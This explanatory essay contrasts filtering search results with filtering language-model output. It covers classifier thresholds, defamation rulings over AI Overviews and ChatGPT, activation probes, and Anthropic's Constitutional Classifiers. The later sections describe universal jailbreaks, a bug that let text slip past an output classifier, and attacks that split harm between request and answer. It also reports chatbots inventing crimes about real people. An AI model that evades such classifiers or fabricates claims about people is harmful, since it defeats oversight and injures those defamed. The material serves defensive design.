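# Why filtering generated text differs from filtering retrieved documents

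## How a search engine and a language model each answer a question

Content filtering means checking text against a set of rules and acting on whatever breaks them. Search engines have filtered web pages for decades. Chat services such as ChatGPT filter the replies of a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The rules are often similar, and engineers build both kinds of filter from similar parts, but a search engine and a language model arrive at the text they show in very different ways.

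One harmless question for comparing them is "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult?" According to the British National Health Service's *Paracetamol for adults*, last reviewed in March 2026, an adult may take one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, must leave at least four hours between doses, and should not take more than eight tablets in 24 hours. NHS Fife (2025), a Scottish health board, gives the same limit as 4,000 mg. People who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose, and the drug may not suit people who have liver or kidney conditions or depend on alcohol. Cold and flu remedies can also contain paracetamol, so a person can exceed the limit without noticing, and too much can damage the liver. A short answer can therefore be correct but leave out a fact that a particular reader needed.

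### From the web to a list of links

A search engine does most of its work before anyone asks anything. Google, in its guide for website owners, divides the process into three stages, the first of which is crawling. No central registry of web pages exists, so programs called crawlers follow links from pages they have visited to new ones and download what they find. They also run each page's scripts, as a browser would, because many sites load their text that way.

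In the second stage, indexing, software analyses each page and stores the result in the index, the collection of documents from which a search engine draws its results. Google says its index contains hundreds of billions of pages and compares it to the index at the back of a book, with an entry for every word on every page. When several pages have nearly the same content, the software groups them and keeps one as the main version. web.dev's *How search works* gives the example of an apple pie recipe that appears at two addresses. The software leaves some pages out of the index, sometimes because they are low quality.

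Only the third stage happens after the user enters a query. The engine looks up the query's words to find matching documents, then ranks them by estimated relevance and quality. Google says that relevance alone depends on hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device. The user then sees a list of titles, extracts and links, and chooses what to open.

The documents on such a list can disagree. Medthority, a site for healthcare professionals, has a product summary for 500 mg paracetamol tablets that was last updated in 2019. It gives a limit of 3,000 mg a day for adults over 55 kg, a quarter less than the NHS figure. A search engine can list both pages and leave the reader to compare their dates and publishers. Both pages existed before the question was asked, and their text stays the same unless their publishers edit it.

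### From the request to a sentence

A language model working without a search engine has no such list. During training, software adjusted a very large set of numbers inside the model until its predictions fitted the training text. The model uses those numbers to generate an answer about paracetamol, rather than taking it from a particular stored page.

When the request arrives, software first cuts it into tokens. A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step, and models take in their input in the same units. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, put the company's traffic at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. From all the tokens so far the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.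 The loop stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is thus a product of many small steps:

P(answer | request) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × P(token 3 | request, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose the model has written "The maximum dose for an adult is". The next token might be "eight", which leads to tablets, or "4", which leads to grams or milligrams, or "usually", which allows a warning to follow. Each choice changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. Two people who type the same question can therefore receive different sentences, one with advice about body weight and one without. Both sentences may well be new.

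Most chat services also stream their answers, meaning they show the text while the model is still writing it, so that the user doesn't have to wait for the whole answer. The user may therefore have read "eight tablets" before the model has produced the sentence about people under 50 kg, and before anyone could know whether that sentence was coming.

### A search engine with a model on top

Search engines and language models increasingly come as one product. Google's AI Overviews, for example, are summaries that a language model writes in answer to a search. They appear above the ordinary results, with links to supporting pages. Pichai said in May 2026 that they reached over 2.5 billion people a month.

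Google describes the method behind them as retrieval-augmented generation, in which its ranking systems retrieve pages from the index and a language model writes a summary from what those pages contain. The model may also generate further queries, a step Google calls query fan-out. For a user who wants to rescue a lawn full of weeds, the extra queries might cover the best herbicides and ways to remove weeds without chemicals. For the paracetamol question, they might cover low body weight or cold remedies. The user first reads the model's new text instead of a list of pages. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains that generative AI learns patterns from data and uses them to create something new, and warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

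Many searches never get a summary. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, summaries appear only where its systems determine that they add something to ordinary search. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending American queries over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got a summary for 13.7% of them. Queries phrased as questions produced a summary 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the rest. Trending queries don't represent all searches, so the rates for everyday health questions may well differ. Still, someone who types out the full paracetamol question is probably more likely to see generated text than someone who types "paracetamol max dose".

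### What a classifier does

Search engines and chat services both rely on classifiers, which are models that score how likely a text is to break a rule. Some classifiers score an answer together with the request that prompted it, and others score a language model's internal activations instead of its words.

OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free classifier that developers can add to their own applications. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm. In one sample result, a frame from a war film scored 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and close to zero for everything else. The classifier flagged the frame for violence but not for graphic violence. A flag is a classifier's decision that a text needs action, and the threshold is the score above which a result counts as a flag. Google's machine learning lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*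 shows how the threshold changes which emails a spam filter flags. If one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 flags both and a threshold of 0.95 flags only the first.

At any threshold, the classifier will make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless text that it flags, such as a correct paracetamol answer that mentions overdose. OpenAI warns developers that even a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing. A false negative is a harmful text that it misses, such as an answer that allows sixteen tablets a day. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives and increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

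How bad the errors are in practice depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. This table shows invented numbers for a service that produces a million answers a day and a classifier that flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. In the last column, the engineers have raised the threshold, so the classifier flags only 70% of harmful answers but also only 0.1% of harmless ones.

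| Per million answers | Base rate 10% | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 0.1%, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 90,000 | 900 | 700 |
| Harmful and missed (false negatives) | 10,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Harmless and flagged (false positives) | 9,000 | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 91% | 8% | 41% |

The classifier is the same in the first two columns. Only the traffic has changed, and the flags have gone from mostly right to mostly wrong. If b is the base rate, r the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags and f the share of harmless texts that it flags, then

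share of flags that are correct = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

When b is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is also very small. The higher threshold helps with this, but it also lets 200 more harmful answers reach users.

Accuracy alone hides the problem when nearly all cases are negative. In an example from teaching material by EPFL, a Swiss technical university, 97% of cases are negative, so a model that always answers "negative" is 97% accurate. In the middle column of the table, a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with about 99.0% for the real classifier. A service also doesn't know the true counts, so people have to read and label a sample of the traffic to estimate them.

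Real base rates can be as low as the invented one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* calls mental-health conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare". EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. The share of all messages is probably even lower, since these people also use ChatGPT for other things. A filter for such conversations therefore has to find something very rare, and it can still fail a very large number of people.

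### Which harms the filters look for

Companies build filters against dangerous instructions, abuse, false claims about people, bad medical advice and spam, among other things. Search services prioritize these problems very differently from chat services.

Search engines constantly have to deal with spam, because a high ranking is worth money and people publish pages purely to get one. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) names SpamBrain, an AI system dedicated to fighting spam, and SafeSearch, which screens out explicit material. Google also applies a stricter standard to what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" queries, such as the paracetamol question, where bad information could do serious harm. When a chat model answers without searching, no outside pages compete for a place in its answer, so this kind of spam hardly arises.

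OpenAI's moderation tool has thirteen categories, including subdivisions, which cover harassment, hate, advice on illegal acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. None covers spam, medical error or false claims about a person. A friendly answer that recommended sixteen tablets a day for a headache would fit none of the categories, so a developer who relied on the tool alone would have no protection against the wrong dose. OpenAI can work on medical accuracy in other ways, above all in training.

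False claims about people also originate differently in the two systems. When a search engine lists a defamatory page, someone else wrote the page and can correct it, but an accusation that a language model makes up may not appear on any page.

Both search engines and language models can give bad medical advice, and generated text can mislead even when every number in it is correct. Android Authority's *Google AI Overviews pulled over wrong medical advice* describes a case The Guardian uncovered, in which AI Overviews gave standard ranges for liver blood tests without mentioning that they vary with age, sex and ethnicity. In response, Google removed the summaries for certain search phrases. Answering "eight tablets" without the warning about body weight would be a similar mistake.

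### A difference in kind or in degree

Filtering generated text arguably differs in kind from filtering retrieved documents. A search filter checks pages that already exist. The NHS page has an address, a publisher and a review date, and Google can examine it days before anyone asks about paracetamol. A chat filter must check a sentence that was generated a moment ago for one user and may never occur again. Checking the sources does not ensure that the generated text matches them. Xu and colleagues broke the AI Overviews they had collected into 98,020 claims, compared each with the pages cited for it, and found that 11.0% lacked support. The cited sites were on average more credible than the ordinary first-page results beside them, but the quality of a source had little to do with whether the claim matched it. The 11% is probably somewhat too high, since most of it consists of claims that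 the researchers could not find in the text they managed to download. An unsupported claim also need not be harmful. However, about 4% of all claims conflicted with the cited pages, and no filter that looks only at pages would have caught those.

The rival view is that filtering generated text differs from filtering retrieved documents only in degree. Google argues roughly this about AI Overviews. It describes them as rooted in its core ranking and safety systems, and it applies its existing content policies and spam protection to them. There are also other reasons for this view. Search engines have long handled unfamiliar text, because crawlers bring in pages that no one has judged before, and they also assemble a new page of results for every query. A classifier computes its score in the same way whether a person or a model wrote the text. On this view, the only change is that there is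 more text to check and less time to check it. However, Google's argument depends on its search index, and a chat model that answers from its training alone doesn't have one.

If filtering generated text differs from filtering retrieved documents only in degree, search-quality methods should carry over to language models once engineers have made the classifiers faster and adjusted the thresholds. If it differs in kind, some of those methods will fail however well engineers tune them, because they depend on a document that exists before the question does.

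## Stored documents can be labelled once, and generated text cannot

Search-quality work depends on judging a page today and using that judgement again next month. The argument that this fails for language models has four steps:

1. A web page has an address, and its text stays the same until the publisher edits it.
2. A label such as "spam" or "adult" can therefore sit in a database next to the address. The search engine can reuse it for every later query, a reviewer can check it, and the publisher can appeal against it.
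3. A generated answer has no address before the model writes it, and the same request may produce different words next time.
4. No stored label can be waiting for such an answer, so software has to compute one when the model writes it.

The first step is only roughly true. Publishers edit their pages, and some spammers show the crawler one text and visitors another, which search engineers call cloaking. Search engines respond by crawling again and replacing old labels. The third step also has an exception. Once a chat service saves a conversation, staff can label the answer, discuss it and correct the label, as they can with any stored text. The label may help engineers train the next model, but the user has already read the answer by then.

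### What search engines keep on file

Spam and adult-content labels are the simplest case. If Google's software has judged the NHS page on paracetamol to be neither spam nor explicit, it doesn't need to judge the page again for the next person who asks about the maximum dose. When a human reviewer at Google finds that a site breaks the spam rules, Google records a "manual action" against it and may remove its pages from the results or rank them lower. The owner can read the notice, fix the pages and ask for reconsideration. This process works only because the owner and the reviewer are looking at the same pages.

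Companies can identify known illegal files even without their address. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and similar bodies keep lists of hashes of child sexual abuse images. A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file. With an ordinary hash, changing one pixel changes the whole string, so companies use perceptual hashes such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which stay almost the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. A search engine can then recognise a copy without anyone looking at the image again. This doesn't work for images that nobody has judged before, including any that a model has just generated.

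Google handles copyright removals using lists of web addresses. Under American law, a rights holder sends Google a notice identifying the infringing pages, Google removes them from its results, and a page's owner can object with a counter-notice. By Google's count, rights holders had reported more than ten billion addresses by late 2024. Software can process a list that long, though no team of people could read all the pages on it.

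The European right to be forgotten works through delisting, which means removing a document from some or all search results while it stays on the web. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, had objected that searches for his name led to 1998 newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property to pay social security debts. In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can ask a search engine to stop showing such links in searches for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date. The newspaper could keep its page. Google's transparency report now lists well over a million requests, covering more than five million addresses, and Google has delisted roughly half of the addresses it has ruled on. Anyone whose request Google refuses can go to a data protection authority or a court.

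Each successful request in effect adds a name and an address to a table. A language model that answers from its training can produce the name, but it has no address to record with it.

### How often an answer repeats

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could in principle write a very large number of different answers of 200 tokens:

100,000^200 = (10^5)^200 = 10^1000

Nearly all of these are nonsense, so the figure exaggerates the problem. But if only two tokens made sense at each step, there would still be 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60, possible answers. If the 3.2 quadrillion tokens that Google reports handling each month all went into 200-token answers, Google would produce 16 trillion answers a month and need about 10^47 months to write each possible answer once.

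Even this count is misleading, because a model doesn't choose evenly among the possibilities. Suppose the likeliest token has probability p at every step, although in a real model p varies a lot from one token to the next. The likeliest answer of n tokens then appears with probability p^n. With p = 0.95, the likeliest five-token answer appears 77% of the time, but the likeliest 200-token answer appears only about once in 29,000 attempts. With p = 0.99, the 200-token figure rises to 13%. When a model gives high probability to one token at each step, its short factual answers therefore repeat constantly, but its long answers mostly don't. Engineers can remove most of the randomness from the sampling, but users will still phrase their questions differently and ask them after different conversations.

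Repetition matters because careful review is expensive. If a reviewer's decision costs $5, that works out to 0.0005 cents per showing for a page that appears a million times, but the full $5 for an answer that appears once. A chat service can therefore afford to have people read only a sample of its answers and has to leave the rest to software.

### Liver tests, blocked names and autocomplete

A company that can't label a generated answer in advance can try labelling the query, which stays the same. As far as outsiders can tell, Google did this in January 2026, when it removed misleading liver-test summaries that The Guardian had found. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* names the two affected queries, which asked for the normal ranges for liver blood tests and liver function tests. Android Authority noted that Google did not remove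 summaries from health searches in general.

A label on a query can miss paraphrases of it. TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reports that when the Guardian tried "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", where LFT stands for liver function test, Google still produced summaries at first. Later checks found none. Google may have lengthened its list of queries, or it may have changed how it handles the whole topic. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reports that a spokesperson would not comment on individual removals and said the company focuses on broad improvements. The case shows that a company can close such a gap within days once a newspaper has pointed it out, but fewer people will test the gaps that no newspaper reports.

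In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the service stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier invented a bribery conviction for Hood and a sexual harassment accusation against Turley. OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer", saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, but several of the other names stayed blocked for the time being. Users reported that the names caused no errors when they used the same models through OpenAI's interface for developers, which suggests that the block came from a separate filter on the text rather than from something the model had learned.

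Because a name is stable, the filter stopped the false claims, but it also stopped every true sentence about the same person and about anyone who shared the name. A delisting decision is much narrower, since it can remove a single old article from the results for a name and leave the rest. OpenAI had faced this problem earlier in 2024, when the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could not block it without blocking everything else about the person.

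Autocomplete, the list of suggestions that appears as someone types a query, complicates the argument because software generates the suggestions, yet removing them works fairly well. Google bars several kinds of prediction, including hateful and sexually explicit ones. When one gets through, staff remove it and often remove close variants too, though users can still type the words themselves.

Autocomplete predictions are much easier to put on a list than 200-token replies, probably because they are shorter and less varied. Predictions are a few words long and come largely from other people's searches, so the same ones recur and a list of banned predictions can catch them. Autocomplete is therefore a counterexample to any claim that generated text as such cannot carry a stored label.

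German law also has a separate rule for autocomplete. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2013 that Google is in principle responsible for its suggestions, because its own program forms the word combinations, but that it normally has to act only after learning of a possible violation. A Munich regional court summarised that ruling in LG München I (2026), a case about false statements in AI Overviews. In that case, when someone typed the name of a publishing business, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"). Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview that began by confirming it.

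### How much reuse can engineers win back?

Search engines usually answer new queries with old pages that they have already labelled. Google has long said that about 15% of the queries it receives each day are new. A new page needs a first judgement, as a generated answer does, but the search engine can keep the page out of its index until the judgement is ready and then use the result for as long as the page stays the same. A chat service has a few seconds at most to judge an answer, and soon has another new one to judge.

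A better reply is that answers cluster by meaning. The paracetamol answer may have thousands of wordings, but they make perhaps a few dozen different claims. False claims also recur. The American activist Robby Starbuck has sued Google over 22 statements that he says its AI produced between August and October 2025. Four of them, on four different days, placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) adds that he had previously sued Meta because its chatbot made the same false claim, in a case he later dropped. Either company could have stored the judgement that the claim was false and used it again.

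The company would still have to recognise the claim in each new sentence. Software can compare a new answer with stored ones by converting both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, but small changes in wording can matter more than large ones. Many such systems rate "Do not take more than eight tablets" and "Do not take more than eighteen tablets" as almost identical, and rate "The limit is 4 g", which is correct, as rather different. Loose matching will pass a dangerous answer because it resembles a safe one, and strict matching will find few matches. Storing claims saves the work of deciding whether a claim is true, but someone still has to build a classifier that finds the claim in new text, and that classifier will produce false positives and false negatives.

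Models also repeat text from their training data, and the methods used to filter stored documents work almost unchanged on these repeats. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has a setting that compares its suggestions with public code and suppresses those that match a long enough stretch. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable for reproducing the lyrics of nine German songs. A filter could catch such output by comparing it with a list of protected lyrics, much as filters catch known images by comparing their hashes with a list.

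The saving depends on h, the share of answers that match something a reviewer has already judged. If a review costs $5 and looking up a match costs almost nothing, the average cost per answer is (1 − h) × $5. At h = 90%, that is 50 cents, which is much less than $5 but still 100,000 times the cost per appearance of the page that appeared a million times. To equal that page's cost, 99.9999% of answers would have to match. No chat service is likely to get near this for long personal conversations, but I expect stored judgements to save a lot of work on copied text, standard factual questions and a small number of notorious false claims.

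### Who counts as the author

Notice and removal also depends on someone else having written the text. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes two categories in German law. A search engine that only lists other people's pages is an indirect interferer. It becomes liable if it knows of a manifest violation and fails to act. A direct interferer has caused the violation itself and can't wait for a notice.

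On 28 May 2026 the Munich court put Google in the second category. The claimants were two Munich publishers that AI Overviews had associated with subscription traps and other dubious practices in January 2026, apparently by confusing them with unrelated businesses. None of the linked pages made this connection, and the page listed first as a source did not mention the publishers at all. The court found that Google's AI had given its own answer, with its own wording and structure, and had even advised customers on what to do. It attributed the statements to Google because Google had introduced the AI and alone controlled its algorithms.

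Google replied that the links showed the information's sources, and that users know they have to check what an AI tells them. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if a reader could find the truth inside the paper. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

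Google also asked the court to treat AI Overviews the way German courts treat ordinary search results. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice refused to make search engines check pages in advance, partly because nobody could use the internet without search engines and partly because search engines have no contact with the people who write the pages. The Munich court thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because people can search well without them and Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone.

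A person defamed by a web page can sue its writer. Here the linked pages did not contain the accusation, so if Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a less obvious falsehood would have had nobody to sue.

The publishers' complaint shows that notice and removal fits generated text badly. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February produced a text that was similar in its main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the overviews began to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that the case was over because the old text no longer appeared.

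For a web page, that would often have solved the practical problem. But the court held that the danger of repetition remained, because Google had not signed a binding promise to stop and could not rule out that its algorithms would show the claims again. It also rejected Google's complaint that the publishers had not specified the search terms. The injunction covers eight claims about one company and seven about the other, as the overviews presented them, and Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

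The ruling is an interim injunction from a court of first instance, and Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google will appeal. Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the same view, and points to rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, the last of which may go to the Federal Court of Justice. I think this overstates the agreement a little, because four days after the Munich judgment, in LG Berlin II (2026), a Berlin court rejected a perfume manufacturer's application against AI-generated texts about cheap imitations of its scents. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that those texts largely followed the ordinary search results and linked every statement to a matching result. The court decided that users would see the texts as search information and not as Google's own advertising.

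The Berlin court was deciding a different question, under trademark law, and the German law firm SKW Schwarz considers the two decisions compatible. In the firm's view, the further a text goes beyond its sources, the more likely the provider is to count as its author. If that is right, the same feature can produce someone else's information in one answer and Google's own statement in the next. Given how many unsupported claims Xu and colleagues found in AI Overviews, answers that count as Google's own statements can't be very rare. Google would not know which kind of answer it had produced until the text had been generated.

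In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people write, which clearly covers a list of search results. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses why it does not protect AI-generated text. Courts have not settled the question, and Google did not rely on the statute when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's case. Google argued instead that Starbuck had not properly alleged damage, publication to other people or "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were.

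In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge, Adams (2026), let the case go ahead on 24 July. She had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true, and she took no position on whether his claims would succeed. In an earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, after the evidence showed that ChatGPT had warned its user about errors and nothing showed that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the particular answer would probably be false. Starbuck, by contrast, says he did tell Google. Its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements in his suit came after that.

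Adams accepted that the letters might have identified the same 22 statements. The sentences in the lawsuit did not yet exist, so the letters could only have described claims that the AI had generated before. Some of the later accusations may also have been new. The last one, from October, was that Starbuck had shot a man in the leg. A copyright notice identifies a page that Google can find and remove, but a letter about a chatbot can at best warn of the kind of statement it will generate next. The Delaware case may eventually settle how much warning is enough to prove knowledge.

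It is also harder to prove that other people saw a generated statement. Anyone can open a defamatory web page, and archives may hold old copies, but Starbuck has to show that other people received statements that may have appeared on one screen each. He cites two people who approached him about output they had received from Google's AI, and a response from the AI stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constant falsehood. Adams allowed the figure at this early stage because it was possible. I think the AI quite likely made the figure up, since language models don't normally have access to records of what other users have seen.

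Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have better evidence of harm. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers told the company they had cancelled their contracts after Google searches led them to believe it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, although no such lawsuit existed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel puts the claim at over $100 million. The courts have so far dealt mainly with where to hear the case. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that a federal judge found in January that Google had tried too late to move it out of state court.

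Private individuals in Europe can also use data protection law, which gives them a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint for a Norwegian man who ChatGPT said had murdered two of his children, and asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. The Munich publishers could not rely on this right because they are companies.

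Under the Munich ruling, a provider that receives a complaint has to prevent the claim from returning in any wording, not just remove one text. The judges suggested comparing each Google overview with the pages it is based on. Google would have to do this for every new overview, and a chatbot that answers without searching has no source pages to compare its answer with.

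## Where the classifier sits

The Munich judges suggested that Google compare each AI Overview with its sources, which means checking every new text. Engineers then have to choose where in the system to run the check. An early check can stop a harmful request before the model writes anything, but it can examine only the request. A late check can also examine the answer, but by then the user is waiting for the text or already reading it. Search engines face a similar choice about where to filter.

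### From the crawl to the results page

A search engine can filter at four points. During crawling, the software has a page's address, the links that led to it and the downloaded page itself, and Google already discards some spam at this stage. During indexing, the software can also compare the page with the rest of its site and with other sites, and it can take hours because no user is waiting. At both stages, it has no information about what anyone will search for. When a query arrives, the software has the user's words, language and settings, but it hasn't yet chosen any documents. When it displays results, it has both the query and the chosen documents, so it can hide explicit pictures or remove a delisted page from the results for a particular person's name.

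Each point has a rough counterpart in a chat system.

| Point in search | Nearest point in a chat system | What a filter has to go on there | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Choosing the training data | Documents | Every future request and answer |
| Index | Training the model to refuse | Example requests and answers | The requests that users will really send |
| Query | Input classifier | The request and the conversation before it | The answer |
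| Display | Output classifier or exchange classifier | The answer, with or without the request | What the user will do with it |

Filtering training data is the counterpart to filtering a search engine's crawl, but it gives less control over what users see. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful material in its training data, including sexual content involving minors. A page that Google leaves out of its index cannot appear in the results, but OpenAI's model may still put together content similar to an excluded document from other documents in its training data.

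The index has the weakest counterpart in a chat system, because a chat system has no store of finished answers to inspect. The closest equivalent is safety training, in which engineers adjust the model until it declines harmful requests. This training helps with ordinary users but is much less effective against determined ones. In one automated test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a safety-trained model with no classifiers blocked only 14% of attempts to get information about chemical weapons. Most of the remaining filtering happens at the stages in the last two rows of the table, while a user is waiting.

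In a chat system, a classifier can also read the model's internal state, an option with no real counterpart in search. While the model writes, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, and a small classifier called a probe can score these instead of the text.

### What each placement costs

Suppose a user asks "Can I take sixteen paracetamol tablets a day?" and the model wrongly replies "Yes, that is safe." An input classifier checks only the request, before the model answers, and the request is an ordinary health question. An output classifier checks only the answer, which looks harmless on its own. Only an exchange classifier, which checks the request and answer together, has enough text to detect the mistake, and it would also need training that covers medical errors.

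All three are usually language models, and running a second model adds expense and delay. An input classifier has to process the request once, an output classifier has to keep up with the whole answer, and an exchange classifier has to process both. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of the service. Companies therefore use smaller models as classifiers, but even these cause some delay. In a benchmark in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), separate classifiers with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) took 50 to 90 milliseconds per text on a consumer graphics card. A probe that shared the guarded model's computation added 4 milliseconds.

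The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Engineers find w and b from labelled examples. The model already computes x to write, so the probe adds only the multiplications and additions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, count the operations for an open model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. The probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

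Some options fall between the two. Many recent models come with extra layers that predict several tokens ahead to speed up generation. *Speculative Probing* (2026) describes how to reuse these layers as a classifier, which takes only one or a few extra passes through them. On requests in several languages, this classifier matched or beat dedicated safety classifiers with eight billion parameters.

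Engineers have to train a new probe for each model, and a probe's results can change with the technical set-up even when the model stays the same. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested probes under set-ups that differed from the one they were trained under, for example in numerical precision. Accuracy on requests never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons, but accuracy on generated text changed in 74% of comparisons, by up to 2.35 points. The probes themselves were stable, but tiny numerical differences led the model to write different text, which the probes then scored. A search engine doesn't have this problem when it re-checks a stored page, because the text is the same each time.

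Companies can also combine a cheap classifier with a costly one in a cascade. The cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious cases on. If c₁ is the cheap classifier's cost per exchange, c₂ the costly one's and e the share of exchanges that move up, then

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Escalating an exchange doesn't refuse it, so engineers can set the lightweight classifier's threshold low and accept many false positives. They have to be stricter about its false negatives. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, notes that the strong classifier receives only the traffic that the lightweight one flags. If the lightweight classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the strong one catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%, and improving the strong classifier could raise that to 95% at most.

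### Anthropic's first system

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for both allowed and forbidden uses, and engineers train the classifiers on them. To cover a new danger, they can extend the list and generate more examples.

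The 2025 version used an input classifier and a separate output classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted above all to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are ways of writing requests that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field with little adjustment. They considered these the greatest danger because making a weapon takes many steps, and an untrained person would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

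They tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One seemed to at first, but its author had benefited from a software error outside the classifier, which kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

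The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, too much for a real service. The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

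The best-known results come from two different systems. One withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused far too many requests. The other refused few requests, but it had faced only automated attacks when its results were published. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions that participants in a bounty programme eventually found one universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each classifier contributed on a sample of participants' prompts. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, because participants had often changed their questions so much that even a full answer was of little use. Safety training reduced this to 14%, adding the input classifier brought it to 2%, and adding the output classifier brought it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the harmful answers that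 the input classifier had missed. The researchers did not report results for the output classifier alone on these prompts, so the figures don't show which classifier matters more.

### Putting the request and the answer back together

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked for attacks that still worked against this design and found two broad kinds. Both exploited the separation between the classifiers. An attacker could arrange the exchange so that the request and the answer each looked harmless alone, although anyone who saw them together could have recognised the harm.

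The researchers replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It first judges the request, as an input classifier does, then judges the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, always with the request included. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well in the new role. It used 50% more compute than the pair, since a fairly large classifier now processed the answers instead of a smaller one.

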